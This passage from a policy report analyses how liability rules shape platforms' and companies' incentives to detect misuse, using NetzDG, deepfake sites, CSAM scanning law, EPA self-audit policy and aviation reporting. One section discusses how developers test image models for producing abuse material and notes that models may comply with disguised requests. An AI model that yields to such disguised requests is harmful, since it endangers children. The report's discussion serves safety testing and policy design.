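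The figures show that most deleted comments were lawful, but not that NetzDG caused the deletions. Networks delete spam and insults under their own rules, and the owner of a Facebook page may delete comments that Facebook would have kept, so a high share of lawful comments among those deleted would be unsurprising even without a hate speech law. A better test would compare deletions before and after the law, or count comments that a network deleted because of a legal complaint.

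The German government couldn't settle the question either when it evaluated the law in 2020, because it lacked the data to judge the quality of the networks' decisions, according to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*. The number of posts a network removes is a poor measure of that quality, since it rises both when the network catches more illegal posts and when it deletes more lawful ones.

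Removing offensive posts can distort debate even when the classifier makes no mistakes. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, simulated the removal of offensive tweets from a sample of five million American political tweets. People discuss some subjects more angrily than others, so the removals changed the overall content of the discussion about as much as removing 4 of its 67 topics at random. The simulation deleted every tweet above a certain offensiveness score, whether or not it was illegal, so a law limited to illegal speech should distort debate less.

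### Penalties for single errors and for systematic failure

A fine for each illegal post and a fine for systematic failure encourage different mistakes. Suppose users complain to a network about 19,000 posts, of which 9,000 are clearly illegal. The other 10,000 are doubtful, and only 1,000 of them are illegal.

If the network owes $10,000 for each illegal post it leaves up, keeping all the doubtful posts, 1,000 of which are illegal, will cost it $10 million. It will probably delete all of them, including 9,000 lawful ones. If it instead owes $10 million only when it leaves up more than 20% of the illegal posts it receives complaints about, it can delete the clear cases and keep all the doubtful ones, because it then misses 1,000 of 10,000 illegal posts, or 10%.

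The second rule protects lawful speech much better, but the network could ignore 1,000 of the clearly illegal posts and still avoid the fine. If a regulator lowered the threshold to 10%, the network would need to delete some doubtful posts if it missed even a few clear ones.

The second rule also works only if the regulator can measure the failure rate, which the German government could not do in 2020. Checking whether a network has a complaints form is much easier, and the fines Germany imposed were for administrative failures of this sort. If the threshold is vague, a cautious network may also still delete too much. *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) recommends clear and narrow rules based on existing law.

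FOSTA penalised hosts for individual cases and NetzDG for systematic failure, but too much else differed to conclude that this is why hosts closed services under FOSTA and moderated them under NetzDG. FOSTA threatened website operators with prison, and Craigslist could do without its personals section. Facebook could hardly stop people posting comments in Germany without giving up its business there.

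Article 17 of the EU's Copyright Directive leaves hosts less choice about whether to search. *Facts and Where to Find Them* describes the directive as effectively requiring filters, which makes it closer to compliance-based protection than to notice and takedown. Requiring filters is the most direct way to get hosts to look for unlawful material, but a host can meet the requirement with a filter that blocks too much. Civil liberties groups warned of this in 2019, but their warning was a prediction about filters in general, not a measurement of Article 17's effects.

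### When users move elsewhere

Narrowing immunity can reduce misuse of one service without reducing the total, because users can move to another. Sex advertising had already moved this way before FOSTA. In 2010, Craigslist removed its adult section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, and buyers and sellers went to Backpage.

A more recent test is the Take It Down Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 28 April 2025. About a week later, MrDeepfakes, a well-known site for sharing fake pornography of real people, shut down after a service provider dropped it. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) tracked activity on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They used the other pornography forums on each site to estimate how many deepfake posts there would have been if neither event had happened.

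| Forum | Extra posts per week after the two events |
|---|---|
| Website A, deepfake forum | 737 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" category | 103 |
| 4chan, adult requests board | 3,294 |

The researchers withheld the names of two of the three sites to avoid sending them visitors. They read 1,000 posts that started discussions on the third, 4chan, and 86% were requests for deepfakes, often of the poster's girlfriend, colleague or classmate. They saw no sign that any of the sites was taking deepfakes down.

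These results show that neither event stopped the growth of deepfakes, but they are weaker evidence that users moved from one site to another. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts over seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Weekly posts on Website A alone rose by more than five times that number, so most of the increase probably had another cause, unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier shortly before it closed. AI tools were improving quickly, and comparing deepfakes with ordinary pornography doesn't account for that.

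The timing also makes the results harder to interpret. Activity on Website A began to rise in March, before the House vote and around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, and 4chan was offline for 11 days in April. The researchers could compare 4chan's requests board with only nine others, so a result this extreme would occur by chance about one time in ten.

The study also ended before the Act's main duty on hosts, to remove images within 48 hours, took effect in May 2026. The results therefore concern the new criminal penalties and the expectation of enforcement, and don't show whether the removal system works.

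Closing a site does not always send its users to another. Zeng and colleagues cite research on online piracy in which closing one or two large sites mostly moved users elsewhere, while disrupting many sites at once led some people to pay for legal films and music. They suggest that having internet providers block sites could reach foreign sites too, though they admit nobody has shown this would work for trafficking.

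NetzDG doesn't seem to have driven users away either. Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimate that the networks it covered gained 8.1% more users in Germany, perhaps because stricter moderation made them more pleasant. A small group of extremists could still have left for less regulated services without changing this average much. But people who post on a large social network usually want its audience, which they would lose by moving to a small one.

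People who misuse chatbots have less reason to stay with one provider than people who need a platform's audience. A fraudster who wants a phishing email can use any model that writes well enough. If he switches to one that runs on his own computer, no provider can see the conversation.

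## What does the detection of child abuse images show?

Companies search for CSAM more widely than for most other illegal material, although US law doesn't require them to. According to NCMEC's *Briefly*, platforms send the centre tens of millions of reports a year and discover most of the material through voluntary searches. In Europe, privacy law has twice made those searches legally doubtful. The two episodes are close to an experiment on how companies behave when searching for misuse becomes riskier.

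### A duty to report, but not to search

In the US, a provider's duty to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) begins when it knows about the material. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code, which appears in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires the provider to report CSAM "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it. The report goes to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which makes it available to the police.

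PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* lists the fines for knowingly refusing to report. A first offence costs up to $850,000 for a service with at least 100 million monthly users and up to $600,000 for a smaller one. Repeat offences cost up to $1 million and $850,000, respectively. A company that reports files must preserve them for a year, but it has no duty to monitor its users or scan their files.

Section 2258B protects the company from most lawsuits and prosecutions over reporting and preserving the material. The company needs this protection because the same chapter of the code, GovInfo's *Sexual Exploitation and Other Abuse of Children* (2022), makes it a crime to possess such images. It loses the protection if it acts with malice or commits intentional misconduct.

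This is formally a knowledge-based rule, so a company can avoid every duty by not looking. But each detection probably adds much less legal risk here than in the phishing example. The fines apply to knowing refusals, so a company is unlikely to be fined because a careless employee left a case in a queue. The company also doesn't have to work out the right response, because the statute requires it to send a report. Hash-matching makes known images cheap to find, and few scandals would damage a company more than ignoring them. The commercial benefit of searching can therefore outweigh the legal risk, even though the law offers no reward.

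The same rule encourages companies to report too much. A company risks a large fine if it knowingly fails to report an illegal image, but almost nothing if it reports a lawful one. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reports that only slightly more than half of the tips Germany receives from NCMEC concern material that is relevant under criminal law. Some of the rest may concern material covered by US law but not by German law.

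The police and NCMEC don't always agree on what share of reports are criminally relevant. The Swiss federal police said that just under 10% of about 9,000 reports in one year were. NCMEC's analysts then looked at every image and video in the 2020 reports for Switzerland and estimated that at least 63% of the image-based reports contained graphic abuse, even under a narrow definition (NCMEC, 2022). The two percentages cover slightly different sets of reports, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

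### Why Congress has not required a search

Congress could order companies to search, but the order might make offenders harder to convict. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant, but not by a company that searches its own servers for its own reasons. If a statute forced the company to search, a defendant could argue that it had acted as the government's agent and searched his files without a warrant. A court that agreed could exclude the images, which are often the main evidence.

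Strong encouragement might have the same effect as an order. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed but did not require railways to carry out certain drug and alcohol tests on their workers. The court still applied the Fourth Amendment, partly because the government had removed legal obstacles to the tests and made clear that it wanted the results. It upheld the tests as reasonable, so government involvement doesn't always make a search unlawful. But if AI providers could keep a safe harbour only by scanning conversations for crimes, defendants could similarly argue that the Fourth Amendment applied to the scans.

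The Fourth Amendment also affects how companies search. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four email attachments to known abuse images, and Google reported them without any employee opening them. An investigator then opened them without a warrant, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that search unlawful. A company that wants its reports to be useful in court therefore has a reason to have an employee look at each file before reporting it, which gives the company the kind of knowledge that other safe harbours encourage hosts to avoid.

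### Europe's first legal gap

In the EU, messaging services that scanned for child sexual abuse material began to risk breaking the law on 21 December 2020. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) explains that a new definition brought webmail and internet messaging under the ePrivacy Directive on that date. The directive protects the confidentiality of communications, and it had no exception for detecting such material.

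Facebook and some other companies stopped using their detection tools in Europe, according to WeProtect's *Defending the privacy of child sexual abuse victims online*. Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn, Roblox and Yubo announced that they would continue. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, praised those five for taking the risk and called the new rules "a stunning example of getting legislation wrong" (IWF, 2020).

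NCMEC, which receives the reports, also compiled the figures. Reports about the EU fell by 46% in the first three weeks, 51% in the first six and 58% in the first 18. The annual totals show a similar decline.

| NCMEC's figures | 2020 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports worldwide | 21,751,085 | 29,397,681 | +35% |
| Reports about the EU | 1,046,350 | 555,831 | −47% |
| Files in the EU reports | 4,265,151 | 1,783,478 | −58% |

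The 58% figures for reports over 18 weeks and for files over a year are the same by coincidence. The fall looks larger when the EU is compared with the rest of the world. Reports about other countries rose by 39% in 2021. If EU reports had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 1.46 million. The actual number was 62% lower than that.

This is good evidence that legal risk can stop companies from searching, but the law may not have caused all of the decline. NCMEC acknowledges that other factors affect the figures, and it was leading the campaign to restore permission when it published them. The first three weeks included Christmas and New Year, but the holidays can't explain why the fall had reached 58% by late April.

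A temporary exemption, which EU law calls a derogation, allowed companies to scan again from 2 August 2021, but NCMEC found that the decline in reports continued through the rest of the year. Companies may have needed months to restart their systems and meet the new conditions, or something else may have reduced reports as well. The figures count only the reports companies sent to NCMEC, so they don't show whether abuse became more or less common.

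### The second gap

The EU extended the exemption in 2024, but Parliament and the member states could not agree on another extension, and it lapsed on 3 April 2026. The law firm Freshfields warned in *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026) that some providers might suspend detection, citing the 58% fall as a precedent. Germany's federal police, the BKA, predicted a drastic drop in tips.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced the next day that they would keep scanning. Manaud reports in *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily* that the European Commission refused to comment on whether this was legal. The Commission acknowledged that scanning was the only way to discover some abuse, but said that child protection should not depend on companies' business decisions.

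The predicted collapse in tips did not happen in Germany. In June, the BKA was still receiving more than 500 a day from NCMEC. The number had fallen slightly, but the police said it often fluctuated and they could not link the fall specifically to the lapse.

Much of the contrast with 2020 is probably due to Meta, Facebook's parent company, because Facebook stopped scanning in the first gap and Meta continued in the second. When a few companies supply most of the reports, one company's legal judgement can change the total more than the law does. Meister also notes that the companies cited other legal grounds, including the Digital Services Act and their own terms of service, so they may have thought their legal position was stronger than in 2020.

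Meister concludes that the practice shows that an EU law on voluntary scanning is unnecessary. Less than three months of figures from one country are too little to support that conclusion. The tips also include material from public posts and other places that the ePrivacy rules don't protect, so reports about private messages could have fallen by more than the total shows. No EU-wide count for the second gap seems to be public yet. Four large companies with expensive lawyers may also be willing to take a risk that a small messaging service would not.

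### Permission to search is not immunity

The EU restored the exemption in July 2026. The Council gave final approval on 23 July, and the new regulation lasts until 3 April 2028, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026).

The regulation's conditions require a company to use the least intrusive technology available and to assess the effect on privacy before using it. Software that scans text may look only for patterns that suggest abuse, without working out what the message is about. A person must confirm any suspected new image or attempt to groom a child before the company reports it. Users must have a way to complain, and the company must publish its error rates every year.

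In return, the company is allowed to carry out a search that the ePrivacy Directive would otherwise prohibit. The regulation offers no immunity for what the company finds, and the company still needs a legal basis for the search under the EU's general data protection law. US law is almost the reverse, with few obstacles to searching and specific protection for reporting.

| Question | United States | EU since July 2026 |
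|---|---|---|
| May a company scan private messages for CSAM? | Generally yes | Yes, under conditions and only without end-to-end encryption |
| Must it scan? | No | No |
| Must it report what it finds? | Yes | Yes, if it relies on the exemption and has verified its suspicion |
| Does this law protect it from claims over reporting? | Yes, with exceptions | No |

During the second gap, messaging companies lost their clear permission to look for abuse images, but the Digital Services Act could still make hosts liable for illegal material they knew about and left up. IWF's *‘Irresponsible failure’* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that describes companies caught between the two laws. A company could reduce both risks by not looking, which is the opposite of what either law was meant to achieve.

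The need for permission is probably less of an obstacle for an AI provider, because the EU's exemption concerns services that carry messages between people, and most chatbots don't. General data protection law still applies to what their users write. But the provider's larger worry is likely to be its obligations after it finds misuse, and a permission like the EU's wouldn't help with those.

### The privacy objections

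Scanning for CSAM means examining the messages of people who are under no suspicion. The new regulation itself states that voluntary detection interferes with the privacy of every user of a service. It adds that abused children need confidential ways to contact lawyers and adults they trust, so weaker privacy can hurt the children scanning is meant to protect.

Errors add to the problem. If a service carries a billion private pictures a day and its classifier wrongly flags one in 100,000, it will flag 10,000 innocent pictures every day, including some of people's own children in the bath. Opponents also fear that governments could later use the same software to look for other material, such as political content. The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026) reports that when the Commission proposed compulsory scanning in 2022, critics, including the EU's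 own data protection authorities, thought the plan could be a "disproportionate" threat to privacy.

Some survivors reply that the debate gives more weight to the privacy of a service's users than to that of the children in the pictures, who may never have used the service. Their point is serious because each new viewer of an abuse image violates the child's privacy again. But it supports hash-matching, which finds only images that someone has already verified, much better than it supports classifiers, which have to classify pictures that nobody has reviewed, or grooming detection, which has to scan conversations.

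Before the second gap, the European Parliament wanted to limit scanning to known images. Thorn, a child-safety charity that also develops detection software, objects in *A new child safety gap in Europe* (2026) that this would miss grooming and newly made images, including those made with AI. These problems are growing, as Thorn says, but software makes more mistakes in detecting them, so catching them means either using more human reviewers or accepting more wrongful reports.

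End-to-end encryption stops the company from reading messages at all, so the argument about error rates does not arise. The permission in the July regulation does not cover any communication to which such encryption "is, has been or will be applied". This excludes WhatsApp and Signal, as Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) notes. France voted for the regulation but complained in the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) that the wording of the exclusion was very broad.

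A company that encrypts everything will never know what its users send. Encryption also protects users from criminals and spies, so adopting it is weak evidence that a company wants to avoid knowing. An AI provider is less able to avoid knowledge this way, because its model usually has to read a request on the company's computers to answer it.

### Should the search be voluntary or compulsory?

The EU is still negotiating a permanent law. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that a sixth round of political talks ended in late September 2026 without agreement on private messages. The member states want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Parliament wants the law to include compulsory scanning orders, but directed at particular users, groups of users or parts of a service.

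The institution more worried about privacy also wants scanning to be compulsory, because a company scanning voluntarily can examine everyone's messages, whereas an order could be limited to people against whom there is some evidence. A US warrant works on a similar principle. The member states fear that scanning only suspects would reduce the number of images found.

Negotiators also discussed "search plans", in which a company would describe its technology and its safeguards against errors. According to a document Rudl obtained, even the German negotiators weren't sure what these plans involved. Patrick Breyer, a privacy campaigner and former member of the European Parliament, saw the proposed compromise as a way to permanently legalise mass scanning. In *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (2026), he credits public pressure and Parliament's resistance with preventing it.

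The plans resemble compliance-based protection and would have the same weakness if regulators checked only the documents, because a company could describe an excellent system and use a poor one. Published error rates would be more useful, but the Commission has already struggled to assess the earlier exemption because companies reported their figures inconsistently.

### What AI companies report

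NCMEC received more than 400,000 reports connected to generative AI in 2025, compared with 4,700 in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). The research institute Childlight published the comparison using NCMEC's data. Reports rose about 85-fold in two years, but they do not represent 400,000 images or victims, and many don't establish what part AI played.

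The detection of child abuse images covers at least three different events. A user may upload an existing abuse image to a chatbot, or ask a model to create a new one. A company may find such images while checking the data it has collected to train a model. OpenAI's policy is to report both uploads and requests. Amazon has reported suspected images that it found by hash-matching its training data.

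A report of an upload or a request points to a customer, whom the police may be able to identify. A report of an image in training data usually points to a website, and it gives the police little to investigate unless the company recorded where the file came from. Finding the image is still worthwhile, because the company can delete it before training a model on it. A high number of training-data reports is therefore a sign of careful checking and is almost no evidence of how customers behave. A competitor that never checked its data would report fewer images and look safer.

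Anthropic's figures are easier to interpret. Most of its reports to NCMEC came from hash-matching, which checks images against a database of known ones. A newly generated image wouldn't be in the database, so these reports probably concerned existing images that users uploaded. The smaller share that came from a classifier could include AI-generated images as well as photographs not yet in any database.

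Company reports also miss images that people make with models on their own computers. The IWF instead finds the images themselves. In its 2026 appeal to the EU to act, it reported finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The number of images found and the number of reports from AI companies could therefore rise for different reasons, and neither rise shows how well a particular company's safeguards work.

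### Why testing a model can be a crime

The direct way to test those safeguards is to ask the model for an abuse image. Comparable tests for most other kinds of misuse are legal. A tester who persuades a chatbot to write a phishing email can save it, show it to colleagues and use it to improve the safeguards. But a tester who gets an image model to produce CSAM may have committed one crime by producing the image and another by keeping it.

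US law provides a defence for someone who possesses fewer than three child abuse images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. The defence does not cover producing the images, and it is little help to a company that needs to try thousands of prompts to test its model. Section 2258B protects reporting and preserving the material, but not attempts to make a model produce it.

Companies can test a model indirectly by checking whether it refuses a written request, without letting it generate a picture, or by testing separately whether it can produce adult nudity and realistic children. But a model that refuses obvious requests might still comply with a disguised one. Separate tests can also show that a model has both abilities without showing whether its safeguards stop it from combining them.

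Criminal law is broadening. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that EU negotiators agreed in June 2026 on a directive that criminalises new technological offences. Freshfields says the proposal behind it explicitly covers using AI to produce CSAM. The firm also advises companies to make sure that their systems cannot produce such material, which is hard to do if the most direct test is illegal.

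In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. In the United States, Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford University, has argued that fear of prosecution discourages this testing and that Congress should protect companies that do it in good faith.

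Under the British system of prior authorisation, a tester knows before starting whether the law protects it, and the government can insist on secure storage and prompt deletion. But small companies and independent researchers may have to wait for approval, or never get it. A good-faith safe harbour could cover them without a list of approved testers, but a prosecutor might dispute their good faith afterwards, and an offender caught with images could claim that he was testing a model. Prior authorisation seems better for CSAM, because the images are harmful in themselves and relatively few people need to run the tests.

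A company authorised to test its model for this material would still have a record of any test the model failed. Suppose a developer runs 5,000 prompts, obtains 12 illegal images and fixes the weakness a month later. If someone used the weakness during that month to make images of a real child, the child's lawyers could cite the test results as proof that the developer knew about it. A developer that never ran the test would have no such record. An exception to the criminal law would remove this reason to avoid testing only if it also limited how far the results could count against a company that acts on them promptly.

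## Do self-audit protections work in other industries?

Since the 1990s, American environmental regulators have tried to limit how far a company's own findings count against it. Under a self-audit protection, a company that finds, reports and corrects its own violation faces a smaller penalty than one that waits for an inspector. Cybersecurity law and aviation have related arrangements, but there is much less research on their effects.

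### Why a regulator might reward confessions

The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell published an influential model of self-reporting in 1994. Suppose a regulator catches one violator in ten and fines each one it catches $10,000. A company that keeps quiet will pay $1,000 on average. If the regulator charges $999 to anyone who confesses, a company that cares only about money will confess. The expected cost of breaking the rule falls by only $1, so the lower penalty doesn't encourage violations. The regulator no longer has to investigate the companies that confess, and those companies no longer risk the $10,000 fine.

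*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) points out that companies in this model know about all their violations without investigating. That is realistic for a haulage firm whose tanker has overturned. It is less realistic for Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks at its Texas plants, or for an AI provider with millions of conversations.

As in the phishing example, a search can produce evidence against the company, since an angry employee may disclose the results or a court may demand them. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) models this problem and proposes tying fines to a company's efforts to investigate. Suppose a pollution leak carries a $100,000 fine and the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering it, so the expected fine is $10,000. If an audit leaves records that raise the chance to 40%, the expected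 fine rises to $40,000. Cutting the fine to $25,000 for companies that audit themselves returns the expected fine to $10,000, the same as without an audit.

Under this proposal the company wouldn't even have to report what it found. But the regulator would have to estimate how much the audit had contributed to the discovery, and the company would have an incentive to exaggerate its contribution.

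### The EPA's bargain

In several well-publicised cases, companies told regulators about illegal emissions from practices they had thought harmless, and then received large fines. Some states responded with laws that kept audit documents out of court, and others added immunity for violations that companies reported and corrected.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) thought such laws went too far. It issued its own audit policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. One part of an EPA fine recovers what the company gained by breaking the rules, and the other, called the gravity component, punishes the company. The EPA waives the whole gravity component if the company found the violation through a systematic auditing programme, and 75% of it if it found the violation some other way.

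The company must report the violation within 21 days of finding it, before the government or a plaintiff prompts it to, and normally correct it within 60 days. It must also take steps to prevent a recurrence. It gets no reduction for repeated violations, for violations that caused or could cause serious harm, or for anything it found through monitoring that the law already required. The policy is only a guideline for officials, so a company that reports a violation can't enforce the reduction in court.

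### Mostly paperwork

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, which the EPA presented as a success. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the roughly 3,400 violations in 137 completed disclosure cases from 1994 to 1999 with those the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement.

| | Audit policy | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
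| Share of violations that concerned reporting or record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 in administrative cases, $527,236 in court cases |

The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed 600 violations at 314 sites. Of these violations, 511 were failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

Three cases, including GTE's, account for 1,493 of the 3,400 violations, but reporting failures still made up more than 70% when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only one violation per case. A bigger limitation is that the EPA chooses which violations to pursue and presumably favours the serious ones. Minor violations may therefore make up a much larger share of all violations than of those in its enforcement records, in which case the companies' disclosures were less selective than they look.

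One explanation is how the discount works. Suppose the gravity component is a fraction *x* of the total fine *F*, and the EPA would discover the violation on its own with probability *p*. A company that reports pays *F*(1 − *x*), and one that doesn't expects to pay *pF*. Reporting is therefore cheaper when *x* > 1 − *p*, whatever the size of the fine.

GTE had saved only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, and the gravity component was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. Reporting was worthwhile if GTE thought the EPA had more than about a 2% chance of finding out. If a factory has saved so much by postponing repairs that the savings make up half its fine, reporting is worthwhile only if it thinks the EPA is more likely than not to catch it. The policy therefore works worst for the violations that companies have profited from most.

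Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest that some companies may confess to small violations to distract inspectors from large ones. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from confessing to large violations, because people harmed by illegal emissions can more easily use a confession against the company than people affected by a missing form. The data could not distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also couldn't count companies that audited themselves and fixed what they found without telling anyone, although the policy may have encouraged some of them to do so.

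The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Is EPA's Get Out of Jail Free Program Working?* reports that as late as 2008, the EPA itself described many of the disclosures as minor paperwork problems. The number of companies reporting each year had fallen substantially since peaking in 2005. The agency responded with new incentives for companies to audit facilities they had recently bought.

### Do inspections make companies confess?

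In the Kaplow and Shavell model, nobody confesses if the regulator never catches anyone. The evidence from environmental law is mixed. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) cite earlier research, some of it their own, in which facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently paid them more attention.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found that inspections and enforcement made no detectable difference to whether companies used the audit policy. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used it but had been caught breaking environmental law. Large companies were more likely to use the policy. The study concludes that agencies can do relatively little to increase self-policing.

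That conclusion goes too far, because every company in the comparison group had already been caught. Many had presumably been inspected for that reason, which would hide much of the effect of inspections. A fairer comparison would include companies that broke the law without anyone noticing, but researchers can't identify them.

### Did the companies that confessed improve?

Even disclosures of trivial violations could be useful if they came with better internal checks. Toffel and Short tested this with 19,986 facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, 688 of which had disclosed violations. They matched each discloser with facilities in the same industry that had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. They then compared the facilities' later environmental performance, measured by accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such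 as those from burst tanks. This comparison covered only facilities that had to report their toxic emissions.

| Change after disclosure, relative to non-disclosers | All facilities | Clean record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental toxic releases | −20% | −23% | −7%, not statistically significant |
| Inspections | −17% | −23% | No significant change |

The 20% fall is about 0.35 fewer releases a year, from an average of 1.7. A clean record meant no violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before it. Toffel and Short conclude that self-policing helps good companies improve but can't reform bad ones. The evidence for the first claim is stronger, since the difference between the two groups' results for releases was only borderline significant (p = 0.06).

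Matching can't rule out other causes. A factory that hires a conscientious environmental manager may start to disclose violations and spill less in the same year, and it might have spilled less even without the policy. Still, facilities report their own spills, and one that becomes more honest should report more of them, so the true improvement could be larger than the reported one. The journal version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that disclosers also complied better with regulations.

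The fall in inspections is surprising because the EPA had never promised one. One former EPA lawyer told the researchers that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a red flag. In practice, regulators inspected facilities less often if their performance improved and kept watching the others. Fewer inspections may be worth more to a company than a reduced fine, but this reward depends on regulators already knowing the company's record, and nobody has decades of inspection records for AI providers.

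Studies disagree about whether auditing itself, as opposed to disclosure, improves compliance. *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2012) compares two of them. In one, facilities complied better with the Clean Air Act if their parent company reported having an audit programme. The other followed hazardous-waste producers in Michigan and found that auditing had no significant long-term effect. The paper shows that the estimated benefit also depends on whether researchers account for who decides to audit, headquarters or the individual plant.

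Unlike the EPA's rules, Michigan's require a facility to notify the state before it starts an audit if it wants immunity for what it finds. The state can therefore see which facilities are auditing, including those that find nothing.

### Two protections in cybersecurity

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is a compliance-based safe harbour, which protects companies for preparing against data breaches rather than for reporting their own failures. A company sued over a breach has a defence against claims that its security was unreasonably weak if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The company must also update its programme when the framework changes. Because the NIST framework includes monitoring for attacks, the defence gives companies some reason to look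 for them.

There seems to be no good evidence that the law changed behaviour. Such evidence would be hard to find because many companies already follow these frameworks to satisfy customers and insurers, and most large ones operate in many states. Counting reported breaches wouldn't reliably show a change either, since a company that improves its monitoring will discover more of them.

The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is closer to what an AI provider might want. It protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring their own systems for threats and sharing technical details of attacks, provided they follow its rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. Sharing is voluntary, and receiving a warning doesn't create a duty to act on it, which removes much of the legal risk of learning about a threat.

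However, the Act does not protect a company from claims that its own poor security let the attackers in, so it encourages companies to share information about attackers but not about their own security failures. The Act also expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November only until 30 January 2026. Any longer protection depended on further extensions, which is a weak basis for investing in a permanent system.

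### Breach reports that nobody writes

Companies usually investigate a serious breach because they need to get the attackers out, but fear of litigation affects what they write down. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to breaches, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited their contact with the client's staff and restricted who could see their conclusions. Some lawyers asked for no written report.

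The lawyers had good reason to worry. Courts generally can't force a company to hand over confidential legal advice, but they may treat a technical report as an ordinary business document, which lacks that protection. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs an investigator's report on the bank's 2019 data breach.

Interviews reveal a problem that detection figures would miss, though they can't show how often it happens or how many later breaches it causes. A company can detect every attack and still learn little if its engineers never read an account of what went wrong. An AI provider could have the same problem if it investigated a missed case of fraud only through its lawyers, who would have reason to keep the findings from the team that trains the classifier.

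### Why pilots report their mistakes

In 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake weeks earlier and told their employer, but the warning never reached the pilots who crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system and soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences.

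Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs through her assigned altitude. If she reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA can still find that she broke the rules, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence. She loses this protection if she acted deliberately or has broken the rules in the previous five years. NASA removes identifying details before publishing anything, but reports of accidents or crimes aren't confidential.

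The aviation reporting system has received well over a million reports, so people will use such a scheme. That number doesn't measure how safe flying is, because reports can rise when mistakes become more common, when pilots trust the system more or when the form moves online. The protection also affects which errors get reported, since a pilot has more to gain from reporting an error that air traffic control probably recorded than one that nobody saw. The reports are most useful for identifying hazards. If five pilots report misreading the same chart, that is enough reason to redraw it, even if nobody knows how many others misread it.

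*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar anonymous database for AI incidents, run by NIST, and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Compulsory disclosure matters because voluntary schemes tend to miss or exclude the worst cases.

### Conditions that recur, and how well they fit AI

The environmental and aviation schemes both set short deadlines, exclude serious or repeated offences, and protect the confession without legalising the conduct. Both also operate alongside a regulator that can catch those who stay silent. They differ mainly in who receives the report. Pilots confess to a body with no power to punish them, while companies confess to the EPA. This may partly explain why companies send the EPA so much paperwork.

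Of the industries compared here, those covered by environmental law have incentives most like those of AI providers. In both cases, the harm falls mainly on strangers, finding it takes deliberate effort, and the findings can help plaintiffs. But a factory can repair a leak within 60 days, whereas people will keep trying to write phishing emails with a chatbot every day it is available. If an AI regulator copied the EPA's exclusion of repeated violations, a provider could lose its protection in the first week. Excluding serious harm would also remove the protection in the cases where detection matters most.

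Cybersecurity is a better match for the misuse itself, since an outsider causes the harm and changes tactics when blocked. But a company that suffers a breach is usually one of the victims, so it would look for the attacker without any legal encouragement. Aviation is the least similar, because pilots generally know when they have made a mistake and share the danger with everyone else on board.

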